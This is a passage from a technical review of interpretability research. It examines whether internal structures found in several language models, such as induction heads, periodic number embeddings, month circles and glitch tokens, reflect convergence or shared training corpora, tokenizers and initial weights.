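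Language models also affect which text goes into newer corpora. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu learned from Llama 3's ratings of how educational a page is. DCLM's classifier learned to give higher scores to pages that resemble either popular Reddit explanations or synthetic assistant answers. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu has no Llama weights and may not have been trained on any text that Llama wrote, but Llama 3's ratings still influenced which web pages were in its training data. It is unknown whether this influence is strong enough to affect circuits, but a new corpus can no longer be assumed to be independent of older models.

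### An audit of published claims

The counts below, based on these lines of descent, show how many distinct corpora and tokenizers are behind some well-known findings. They err on the high side because they treat an undisclosed corpus as new, although it probably overlaps with the others, and treat the GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX tokenizers as two.

| Finding | Models | Corpora | Tokenizers |
|---|---|---|---|
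| Induction heads (Olsson and colleagues, 2022) | 34 models from Anthropic | 2 | 1 |
| Successor heads (Gould and colleagues, 2023) | GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families | 3 | 3 |
| Function vectors (Todd and colleagues, 2023) | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, three sizes of Llama 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Arithmetic by many simple rules (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, two sizes of Llama 3 | 2 | 3 |
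| Circuits stable across scale (Tigges and colleagues, 2024) | Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters | 1 | 1 |

The induction study has by far the most models but nearly the fewest independent sources. Its two corpora are the general mixture, whose similar versions count as one, and the internet books. The study was not designed to vary the tokenizer, so it counts as having one. Evidence that induction heads are widespread has to come from later work on other developers' models, which provides a good deal of it.

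Function vectors are compact patterns of activation that stand for a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Todd and colleagues extracted them from prompts with a few worked examples and showed that inserting one into an unrelated context makes a model perform the task. Of the five models they tested, the two from EleutherAI share a corpus, the Pile, and most of a design, while the three Llama 2 models differ only in size. The study is therefore closer to two independent observations than to five, and only the Llama 2 results support the claim that the finding extends beyond the Pile.

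Nikankin and colleagues concluded that models do arithmetic with a large collection of simple rules, each sensitive to a feature such as a number's range or last digit, rather than with a single general procedure. Two of their four models were again trained on the Pile, and the other two were Llama models. In 2025 Kantamneni and Tegmark argued that models add numbers by representing them as points on circles of several sizes. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The two papers propose different accounts of arithmetic, which may be compatible, based on nearly the same models. GPT-J also appears in the function-vector study. When several papers report that a kind of mechanism is general, it is worth checking whether they studied the same models.

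Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits for several tasks, including indirect object identification, through training and across sizes of Pythia. They asked whether a circuit found in a small or finished model also applies to larger models and earlier stages of training. Using a single corpus and tokenizer helps answer that question, because only model size and training stage vary. It is a weakness only when someone cites the result as evidence about language models in general.

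Successor heads have the best evidence in the table of recurring across corpora and tokenizers. These attention heads promote the next item in an ordered series, such as Tuesday after Monday or four after three. Gould and colleagues found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, from three developers with three tokenizers. The three corpora are not fully separate, because the Pile includes a collection of Reddit-linked pages modelled on WebText, but no single corpus or tokenizer explains all the results. The explanation has to be something that WebText, the Pile and Llama 2's training data all contain, and weekdays and numbers in order are an obvious candidate.

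## How the statistics of a corpus produce matching internal structure

Successor heads probably depend on ordered series in the training text, but other matches between models can come from simpler statistics. The frequency of each word, or of each pair of words, can leave the same pattern in any model that fits the text, even one that learns nothing else.

### From word counts to vectors

A language model has a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. Many models use the same embeddings both to represent the input and to score candidates for the next token. The score of token n is the dot product e(n) · h, where e(n) is the token's embedding and h is the network's final activation vector. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

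Imagine a model that ignores context, so that h never changes. Its best strategy is to give each token a probability equal to its frequency in the corpus, p(n). This requires

e(n) · h = log p(n) + constant

for every token. Anyone could then read a token's frequency from its embedding along the single direction h, and any regular pattern in the frequencies would also be present in the embeddings. Real models do use context, but their predictions still have to match these frequencies on average.

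How often words appear together also shapes their vectors. If "ski" often appears near both "December" and "January", training adjusts the vectors of both months to make "ski" more likely, which makes the two vectors more alike. Two models with different seeds will have different numbers in their vectors, but the angles and distances between the vectors can still match because both models fitted the same co-occurrence counts.

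### Periodic number embeddings

The number study by Fu and colleagues shows how much of a match such counts can explain. They treated the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 (N = 1,000 vectors) as a signal that varies along the number line, and measured its repeating patterns with a Fourier transform:

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

The formula multiplies each vector by a wave of frequency ν and adds the results. If the vectors have a component that repeats every T numbers, the terms at frequency 1/T reinforce one another. Otherwise they mostly cancel. A Fourier spike at period T means that ‖F(1/T)‖², the squared length of the sum, is larger than at nearby frequencies.

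The patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 described earlier appear as spikes in this measurement. Fu and colleagues found these spikes in every system they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, newer recurrent designs such as xLSTM and Mamba, and the word vectors of GloVe and FastText. They also found them in the raw counts of number tokens, which involve no model.

The equation for the context-free model suggests why. Its two sides must have the same Fourier transform at every nonzero frequency, so a spike in the spectrum of the numbers' log frequencies forces a spike in that of the embeddings. Jansen and Pollmann (2001) explain how often numbers occur in *On Round Numbers*, which analysed Dutch, English, German and French text and found that a number's frequency depends heavily on its size and roundness. They related roundness to three arithmetical properties, 10-ness,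 2-ness and 5-ness, which match the three periods of the spikes.

Fu and colleagues also used a stricter test, the mod-T probe. The remainder n mod T is what is left after dividing n by T, so n mod 10 is the last digit. The probe is a linear classifier that they trained to predict this remainder from e(n) and tested on numbers it had not seen. They scored it with Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

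κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A κ of 0% means chance-level classification, and 100% means perfect classification. At T = 10, a κ of 85.4% corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%.

A spike is necessary for the probe to work. If the embeddings have no power at period T or its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on), the average vector is the same for every remainder, and a linear probe has no difference in averages to use. But a spike is not sufficient, as Fu and colleagues proved with a simple construction in which each embedding is a single number:

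e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋

The last term counts how many complete blocks of T fit below n. If T = 10 and B is tiny, numbers with the same last digit sit close together on the line, and a classifier can separate the ten groups with nine cuts. When B is large, the numbers sit in their usual order and their last digits cycle from 0 to 9. Nine cuts are then almost useless, because any long stretch of the line contains every last digit equally often. With 1,000 numbers, no linear classifier can beat chance by more than 0.9 percentage points. The spike at period 10 is equally strong in both cases, because it depends only on A.

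How well a probe can separate groups in real embeddings depends on how far apart the group averages are, relative to the spread within each group, along the best direction for the probe. The power spectrum gives the total distance between the averages, but not whether the spread lies in the same directions as the differences between them.

### What the probe score depends on

Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, using Llama 3's tokenizer. They then changed one aspect of the data or of the information available to the model to find out which properties of text the probe needs.

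| Change to training | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None (context of 1,024 tokens) | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Numbers cannot interact | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between contexts | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled by frequency | Chance |

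In the swapped condition, each document kept its words but received a run of numbers from other documents. The numbers still formed a realistic sequence but were unrelated to the surrounding text. In the resampled condition, each number was drawn independently at random, which preserved only the overall frequencies. The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 were nearly identical in all ten conditions.

The probe score therefore reflects several overlapping sources of information. Words near a number help, since a model whose numbers cannot interact still reaches 45.0. Other numbers also help, since the score rises to 77.2 when up to eight can interact. Two older word-vector methods that Fu and colleagues fitted to the same text scored only 27.1 and 29.3, so the transformer extracts more from the text.

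The difference seems to affect what a model can later learn. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of these models on addition, the one trained on original text learned much faster than the one trained on resampled numbers. This doesn't show that the separable embeddings caused the advantage, because resampling also removed everything else a model could learn about numbers from the text.

Architecture also matters. On identical data, the transformer and two recent recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, all scored between about 70 and 85 at period 10. Changing the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) shifted each score by a few points or more, and no optimizer was best for every design. An LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, scored at chance, but it had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer, and its spectrum closely resembled that of the raw token counts.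 A researcher who looked only at spikes in the spectrum would have concluded that the LSTM had learned the same structure as the transformer, or more of it.

Fu and colleagues then gave the LSTM residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The LSTM's score rose from chance to 39 at period 10 and to 85 at period 2. Transformers, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 all have residual connections already, so part of the agreement among these seemingly unrelated architectures may come from that shared component.

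### When the tokenizer supplies the pattern

Training on arithmetic alone removes the influence of ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on addition problems, using two seeds for each of two optimizers. When the problems had numbers of up to nine digits, the spectra in all the runs had sharp spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, and probes at those periods were nearly perfect. When every number and every sum had at most three digits, the spectra differed between optimizers and seeds, and the probes stayed near chance.

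The tokenizer explains the contrast. It splits a nine-digit number into three tokens of three digits each, and each token of the answer must satisfy

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

where a and b are the corresponding tokens of the two numbers. The model has to learn sums that wrap around at 1,000, which favours embeddings that repeat at periods dividing 1,000. In three-digit addition nothing wraps around. The training examples would be the same if the model were adding modulo 1,111, so they give it no reason to prefer periods of 2, 5 or 10.

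Nine-digit and three-digit problems also differ in difficulty and number, but a further experiment kept the problems the same. On six-digit addition, a tokenizer that cuts numbers into groups of three digits produced the spikes and the separable classes, whereas one that gives most six-digit numbers their own token produced neither. The second tokenizer needs a far larger vocabulary, so each embedding gets fewer updates, which may contribute to the difference. The number base also matters, since addition in base 15 led to separable classes at 3, 5 and 15, while addition in base 16 led to none. Fu and colleagues attribute this to 15 being, like 10, a product of two numbers with no common factor, which 16 is not.

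Shared inputs produce matching representations only if they favour one solution over the others. The three-digit runs shared their data, tokenizer and architecture, and still ended up with different representations.

### Is this convergent evolution?

Fu and colleagues call both the spikes and the separable classes "convergent evolution," but distinguishing convergence from inheritance puts the two in different categories.

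The spikes qualify as convergence if the claim is about models trained on text written by people who count in tens. They depend on the frequencies of numbers, which follow similar patterns in at least four languages, so they are not specific to one corpus. But they are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because they also appear in a table of counts.

The 300-million-parameter models all share one corpus and one tokenizer, so they cannot show whether their agreement on the separable classes depends on either. Fu and colleagues also probed eight released models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, which provide better evidence. Five developers trained these models on different text, and all eight scored above 98 at periods 2, 5 and 10, so the agreement probably does not depend on any one corpus. It does depend on a tokenizer that has tokens for whole numbers, because the probe needs an embedding for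 each number. A model such as Qwen, which reads numbers digit by digit, has no such embeddings to test.

Other periods show much less agreement. At period 7, DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.4 and the other seven models were near chance. At period 3, Llama 3 8B and the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba both scored above 99, but Falcon-Mamba 7B scored 48.5. Roundness doesn't create a pattern of period 3 or 7, so the models that scored well must have learned the classes from something else.

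Changing the tokenizer removed the result for addition, so the models inherited that result from the tokenizer. It comes from a general property, splitting numbers into groups of digits, rather than anything specific to Llama 3's vocabulary. Two models with different tokenizers could still agree for this reason if both tokenizers split numbers into groups of digits.

### Circles from co-occurrence

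Language models arrange the months in a circle, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this circle from how often pairs of words appear near each other. The frequencies of individual words cannot explain the circle, because they contain no information about which month comes next.

They start from word-embedding methods such as word2vec, which learn only from these pairs. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i, and P(i,j) the frequency with which words i and j appear within a short distance of each other. The training approximately fits the matrix

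M(i,j) = (P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i,j) + P(i)P(j))

which is positive when two words appear together more often than chance would predict. Earlier work had shown that the learned vectors are the leading eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a pattern across the vocabulary that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. The geometry of the word vectors therefore follows from M, whatever the seed.

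Karkada and colleagues then observed that for months, M depends almost entirely on the interval between them. January goes with March about as often as June goes with August. They call this translation symmetry. It makes each row of the 12-by-12 table of months a copy of the row above, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves, cos(2πkn/12) and sin(2πkn/12), where n is the month and k is the number of cycles per year. Because co-occurrence falls off smoothly as months get further apart, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. Apart from a constant, the leading pair has k = 1, which places month n at the point

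(cos(2πn/12), sin(2πn/12))

on a circle, with the months in order. Historical years have the same symmetry but do not wrap around, so they form an open curve, and the faster waves add ripples to it.

Vectors that Karkada and colleagues fitted to English Wikipedia closely matched these predictions, as did the internal activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The proofs cover only word embeddings. For language models, the evidence for the theory is the Gemma result and earlier findings that language models learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones.

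Karkada and colleagues altered the Wikipedia matrix so that no two months appeared together more often than chance, but the 1,000-dimensional vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words still carried the information because many of them are seasonal. "Ski" goes with December, for example, and "beach" with August. The combined effect of these words on M grows with the size of the vocabulary, whereas pairs of months account for only 144 of its entries. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

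Two models can therefore have the same circle of months without sharing any sentence that lists months. A corpus from Australia would pair December with the beach and August with skiing, but the derivation would still give a circle because it uses only the intervals between months. This makes the circle a good candidate for convergence, but poor evidence that two models do calendar calculations in the same way, since word2vec has the circle and doesn't compute with it.

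Irregularities in these shapes can be better evidence of a shared source than the shapes themselves. The Wikipedia curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has many articles. The same kinks in another curve would suggest similar text, although most large corpora probably contain a lot about the world wars. Other irregularities come from tokenization. Gemma 2 2B reads years one digit at a time, so its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another. The largest pattern of variation in its activations for US states separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. Karkada and colleagues left this pattern out of their comparison because it reflected tokenization.

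### Repetition and the induction circuit

Induction circuits are computations rather than arrangements of vectors, but they also depend on the statistics of the text. They copy what followed the last occurrence of a word, which lowers the prediction error only if the same pairs of words tend to recur within a passage.

In an early study, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) found that transformers learn to use examples in their input when the training data include many rare classes and are bursty, meaning that items appear in clusters. Recurrent models trained on the same data did not learn this, so the data alone were not enough.

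Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured the condition for induction heads more exactly. They generated artificial text from English word-pair statistics and controlled two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that complete the sequence A B … A. Reliability is how often B then follows again. In 60 two-layer models, induction heads formed only when the two were high enough in combination. The fitted boundary is

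reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If 10% of tokens repeat an earlier token A, the token B that came after A has to follow again about 37% of the time for induction heads to form. If only 1% do, B has to follow about 89% of the time. Other properties of language, such as a few very common words and many rare ones, or words that fall into categories, mattered only near this boundary. The exact numbers come from small models with a context of 64 tokens, but the result suggests that corpora can differ greatly and still produce induction heads, provided they are all on the side of the boundary where these heads form.

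The tokenizer can change where a corpus falls relative to that boundary. Aoyama and colleagues note that splitting words into fragments increases the number of repeated pairs. A name split into three tokens, for example, repeats two highly reliable pairs each time it recurs.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the role of repetition in natural text. They trained a billion-parameter model on the Pile but ignored its errors on the 31.7% of tokens that it could have predicted by copying an earlier pair of tokens. The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than that of an ordinary model. Having fewer tokens to learn from does not explain the drop, because a control model trained with the same number of randomly chosen tokens ignored did about as well as the ordinary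 one. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model scored 93.7% on this task, the control 93.5%, and the model that was not trained to predict copyable tokens 13.3%.

Some training passages speed up the formation of induction heads more than others. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each passage contributed to these heads in small Pythia models. The most influential passages were highly repetitive, and many were LaTeX, XML or meaningless repeated strings. Deleting high-influence passages, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads' formation, and duplicating those passages sped it up. Deleting or duplicating random passages had little effect. Yet the models ended with similar induction scores in every case, and the heads kept developing even when Chen and colleagues masked 95% of the passages in the critical period. They conclude that the eventual formation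 of the heads is a "collective property" of the data.

The Pile contains unusually large amounts of LaTeX and code. If induction heads appear at the same time in different models trained on it, its particular contents may be part of the reason. The heads require only the repetition found in ordinary text to appear at all.

Shared training settings can also produce matching times. Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of updates before induction heads emerge is roughly proportional to

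1 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in each update and C is their length in tokens. Model size made no significant difference, and the rule held from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. All Pythia models use the same B and C, so similar timing across their sizes is to be expected and adds little to the case for universality.

The effect of context length C depends on the data, however. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that induction heads emerge more slowly with longer contexts in a minimal artificial task. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet and colleagues, 2025), which studied recall of paired items. They argue that a longer context makes the right item harder to find, but in natural text it also contains more repeated pairs and gives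 the model more tokens per update.

In the most direct comparison of different kinds of data, *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained 127-million-parameter models, each on one of several corpora. They then replaced the tokenizer and embeddings and continued training on English. Models trained on English, German or Turkish formed induction circuits in the first stage. So did models trained on English text with every word replaced by a part-of-speech tag such as "noun" or "adjective". The circuit therefore doesn't require a particular language or actual words.

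Donors trained on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of 64 kinds of matching brackets, did not form the circuit. The boundary that Aoyama and colleagues found probably explains why. Brackets recur constantly in this language, but half the time the next symbol opens a new bracket of any of the 64 kinds, so what followed a bracket before does not reliably predict what follows it now. Parts of speech recur in much more reliable pairs, such as an adjective followed by a noun.

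Fittschen and colleagues also recorded where the induction heads were. Three runs that began with the same random weights in the body of the network, but had different embeddings, data order and tokenizers, had no induction head in common. Three runs that began from the same English donor had induction heads in nearly the same places as each other and the donor. All these runs trained on English web text, which was enough to produce the circuit but did not determine its position. If two separately released models have induction heads at the same layer and head indices, the more likely explanation is that one developer started from the other's weights.

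## How a shared tokenizer can make models look alike

The tokenizer determines which pieces of text a model can treat as units, so two models that share a tokenizer receive the same version of every task. Some similarities between models therefore depend on how the text is split. However, Fittschen and colleagues' models kept their induction heads when the tokenizer changed, so that circuit does not depend on one particular way of splitting text.

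### How a tokenizer is built

Byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary by merging frequent neighbouring pairs in a sample of text, and it records each merge as a rule, in order. To split new text, the tokenizer starts from single bytes and applies the rules in that order until none fits. If early rules merge "t" with "h" and then "th" with "e", "the" becomes one token. A rare word stays split into several tokens because no rule merges them further.

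The merges also leave by-products in the vocabulary. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Qwen3.8 tokenizer, whose rules build "Infrastructure" out of "rastructure". As a result, "rastructure" has its own token, although people hardly ever write it alone.

Before any merging, most tokenizers split the text by fixed rules, and no merge can cross these splits. Because the rules usually separate words, "New York" cannot become a single token however common it is. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "hello" at the start of a text and "hello" after a space are different tokens. WordPiece builds its vocabulary differently, by picking the merges that make the sample text most probable. Google's ByT5 does no merging and uses one token per byte.

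Altıntaş and colleagues document differences among fourteen tokenizers. Llama 3's rules split long numbers into groups of three digits, so 1337 becomes 133 and 7, whereas Qwen 3's rules produce 1, 3, 3 and 7. The tokenizers also split words differently. GPT-4o's splits "Dihydrogen" into D, ih, yd and rogen, while Gemma 2's splits it into Di and hydrogen.

### What the tokenizer settles before training

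An ordinary induction head copies one token at a time, so it can copy a one-token name in a single step. A name split into four tokens requires four correct steps in a row, or some other mechanism that handles the name as a whole.

The tokenizer also determines which positions a circuit has to connect. In the greater-than task, another standard circuit test, a model reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with two digits above 41. GPT-2's tokenizer splits most such years into a century and a two-digit remainder, so attention heads can find 41 as a single token, and the answer is also one token. Llama 3's tokenizer splits 1741 into 174 and 1, which leaves no token for 41. If two models with GPT-2's vocabulary have the same greater-than circuit, the shared split is part of the reason, because a Llama 3 model could not have the circuit in that form.

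The tokenizer determines which words a model has to put back together. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that models rebuild split words internally, as if from an "inner lexicon", in a process called detokenization.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B, split each into pieces, and measured how close the activations at the last piece came to those for the whole word. Some splits produced a much closer match than others. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted nearly the same continuations as after "advanced". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the final "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

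To find the components responsible, Busigin and Pinter paired a split that worked, such as "po" and "or", with one that failed, such as "err" and "or", and copied activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the attention output of the second layer closed 53% of the gap between the two runs. A similar swap between ordinary phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat", had about an eighth of the effect. The attention heads pass along a weak signal about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the last piece.

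Both stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, which came from eight families. Reassembling a word took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding and five to ten in models with learned position vectors. Neither tokenizer nor training corpus explained this difference. The method of reassembly is therefore a good candidate for a mechanism that transformers reading word fragments converge on. But the list of words that need reassembly comes from the tokenizer, so two models with the same tokenizer receive the same words in the same pieces.

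### Glitch tokens

Some shared vocabularies contain tokens that the models using them never learned properly. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that certain strings made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models behave very strangely. Prompts containing these strings could produce insults, or answers that changed between runs at settings that should always give the same answer. They had noticed the tokens while clustering the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, as they explain in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023). The tokens lay unusually close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings in the vocabulary.

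Many of the strings came from obscure parts of the web. A third post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, reports that SolidGoldMagikarp is the name of a Reddit user, and that tokens such as "quickShip" and "catentry" apparently come from an online shop's code. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) summarises the usual explanation, which is that these strings occurred often enough in the tokenizer's sample to enter the vocabulary, but so rarely in the model's training text that training hardly adjusted their embeddings.

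In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched systematically for under-trained tokens by checking the tokenizer, looking for warning signs in the model's weights, and prompting the model to repeat a token. They confirmed that the SolidGoldMagikarp token is under-trained in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which both use essentially GPT-2's vocabulary, but not in GPT-2 itself. The vocabulary makes the defect possible, but whether it occurs depends on the model's own training text. Land and Bartolo also found the same under-trained tokens in several models built on OpenAI's cl100k vocabulary.

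GPT-J and Phi-2 come from different developers, but both fail on the string SolidGoldMagikarp because they inherited a tokenizer entry for it. A model whose tokenizer has no such entry receives the name in ordinary pieces, so it cannot have this defect. Someone who knew nothing about the tokenizers might see both models fail and conclude that the string is difficult for language models in general.

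Newer models still have the problem. Tang and colleagues cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and tested the entire vocabularies of ten open models. They counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this standard, 17% of Llama 3.1 8B's tokens and 12% of Qwen3.8 27B's were glitches. Most of these are probably not under-trained in Land and Bartolo's sense, since a model can be well trained on a word and still miscount its letters.

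Tang and colleagues then replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string, without changing the models' weights. On average, 85% of the glitch tokens then passed all three tests, so the failures depended on how the tokenizer had split the text. The figure probably overstates how many tokens were defective, because splitting any token into shorter pieces should make spelling and counting easier.

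Glitch tokens can also distort comparisons of circuits. If researchers draw the random tokens for an induction test from the whole vocabulary, two models that share it may fail on the same sequences because of the same under-trained tokens. Their scores would then agree for a reason unrelated to their circuits. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by shuffling the tokens of real documents from the Pile.

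### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

Released models with different tokenizers nearly always differ in other ways. The fourteen TokSuite models avoid most of this problem because they share a design, a corpus and starting weights. Each model has about a billion parameters outside its embeddings. The vocabularies range from ByT5's 259 entries to more than 250,000. The training text is 40% English, with the rest split equally among Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

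Altıntaş and colleagues asked the models simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and then altered the text with typos, missing accents, unusual characters and the like. They measured the relative fall in accuracy:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The average fall in accuracy ranged from 0.17 with TokenMonster, an English-only tokenizer with 32,000 entries, to 0.27 with Mistral's Tekken. Decorative Unicode letters reduced accuracy by 53% on average, but by only 11% with the tokenizer of Meta's XGLM, because it converts them to plain letters before splitting the text. Model size mattered less than the tokenizer. With Llama 3.2's tokenizer, the average fall was 0.26 at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 0.22 at 7 billion.

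When Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama-tokenizer model from three sets of starting weights, the average falls were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Nine of the fourteen tokenizers have averages within that range, so their ranking may owe as much to the starting weights as to the tokenizer. TokenMonster's lead is probably too large to be explained this way.

Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) retested the models on standard benchmarks in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*. Within a language, the best and worst models differed by 4.5 percentage points on average, although the gap on one benchmark was 46 points. They also point out that the models range from 1.3 billion to 2.3 billion parameters because a larger vocabulary needs more embeddings.

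TokSuite measures only the models' outputs, so it doesn't show whether the fourteen models form the same circuits, or whether the byte-level model copies a name the same way the others do. The models are public, so researchers could examine their internals, but they would have to allow for two features of TokSuite's design.

The amount of text in a given number of tokens depends on the tokenizer. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, which is about 100 GB of text with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer, 278 GB with the open model Comma's, and 471 GB with Gemma 2's. If the byte-level model lacked some circuit, the cause could be the tokenizer or the much smaller amount of text. A window of 4,096 tokens also holds only about 4,000 bytes with ByT5's tokenizer, compared with roughly 19,000 with Gemma 2's, so a name has far fewer chances to recur in the byte-level model's window.

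Models with different tokenizers can receive different numbers of updates when trained on the same text. When Altıntaş and colleagues gave the same text to models with four tokenizers, the Comma model took about 162,000 updates to process what the Llama model processed in 100,000. The average robustness of the four models hardly changed. Circuits could be more sensitive to the number of updates, since Aoyama and colleagues found that the emergence of induction heads depends on it.

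The TokSuite models' shared starting weights are the other complication. Altıntaş and colleagues combined all fourteen vocabularies into one list and gave each string a single starting vector. Each model started with the vectors for its own tokens, and the rest of the network started identical. This is a sensible way to isolate what causes differences between models, but it adds a shared cause of similarity. If two of the models have an induction head in the same place, the reason might be their shared starting weights or the order of their training documents, which was also the same.

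In Fittschen and colleagues' experiments, sharing random starting weights was not enough to put induction heads in the same places. That result may not carry over to TokSuite, because those runs had unrelated embeddings and different data orders. The two extra Llama-tokenizer models have their own starting weights, so comparing them with the thirteen models that have other tokenizers would give pairs that share neither a tokenizer nor starting weights, though they would still share a corpus and a design.

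### Prompts made of single tokens

Circuit researchers usually avoid alignment problems by choosing words that are single tokens. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) notes that the names in the standard IOI task are single tokens. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) says one practical reason for using the task is that a one-token answer is easy to score. When comparing models, researchers often keep only words that are single tokens in every model.

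*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* applied this rule to Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE. Its indirect object identification (IOI) prompts use 42 names, six places and six objects. Its greater-than prompts leave out years beginning with 19, because all three tokenizers merge the digits of those years differently from those of other years. The rule excluded little here because the three tokenizers are nearly the same.

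With such prompts, each role in the task falls at the same position in every model, so a difference between circuits cannot come from how the tokenizers split words. That makes the paper's main result more convincing, because the circuits differed even though the models received the same tokens. But selecting prompts this way makes agreement between models less convincing, because the words that pass are mostly frequent ones that every tokenizer keeps whole, so no model has to reassemble them.

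Testing only names that are single tokens in both models can overstate how often the models use the same circuit. As an invented example, suppose 30% of names are single tokens in both models, and the models use the same circuit for 90% of these names but only 40% of the others. The models then use the same circuit for 55% of all names (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55), but a study that tests only the single-token names would report 90%.

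The list of usable words can also shrink quickly, and it shrinks most with the models that would test universality most severely. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* started with 4,090 strings, mostly common words from the Pile. Of these, 3,471 were single tokens in all twelve of its Pile-trained models, and 3,355 were still usable with nineteen models and seven groups of tokenizers. But when one model with a 30,000-token non-Latin vocabulary was added, the list fell from 3,471 strings to 152.

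### Comparing models on words they split differently

One alternative is to make a separate word list for each pair of models, so a model with an unusual vocabulary shortens only the lists for pairs that include it. But each pair's score then comes from different words, so the scores need adjusting before they can be compared. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* suggests pairwise lists with such an adjustment, as well as alignment by bytes, but uses neither.

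Byte-level alignment compares models at points in the text where both tokenizers end a token. With "Dihydrogen", GPT-4o's tokenizer ends tokens after the first, third, fifth and tenth letters, and Gemma 2's ends them after the second and tenth. The only common point is the end of the word, which is where Busigin and Pinter found that models assemble the representation of a split word. Comparing the same layer in both models could still mislead. In Llama 2 7B, this assembly was mostly complete by layer 2 for two-piece words but only by layer 6 for six-piece words (counting from zero). A comparison at layer 3 might therefore find a difference that disappears a few layers later.

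Researchers can also treat a whole phrase as one position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) does this with a schema, which labels parts of a prompt by their role. In the greater-than task, "war" and "Black Plague" can both be labelled as the subject, despite their different lengths. The method estimates the importance of every connection between tokens, adds up the values for connections that link the same two roles, and averages over the prompts. In tests with two models and three tasks, the resulting circuits reproduced the models' behaviour with fewer connections than circuits that ignored position.

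Haklay and colleagues designed schemas for prompts of varying length, and the same approach could also align models with different tokenizers. However, it would make some circuits look more alike than they are. A model that reassembles a name from three tokens and a model that receives it as one token could both appear as a single "name" position connected to the output. To detect the difference, researchers would have to examine the connections within each span of tokens separately.

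The most direct approach is to study tasks that use multi-token names and words. Feucht and colleagues did this for copying in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Each of their prompts contains random tokens followed by a multi-token name or phrase, then repeats that sequence up to the first token of the name. They took each head's output at the position just before that final token and copied it into the same position in a run whose first half contained different tokens. They then measured whether this made the name's second token more likely at the end of the prompt. A head that raises this probability probably carries information about the whole name rather than only its first token.

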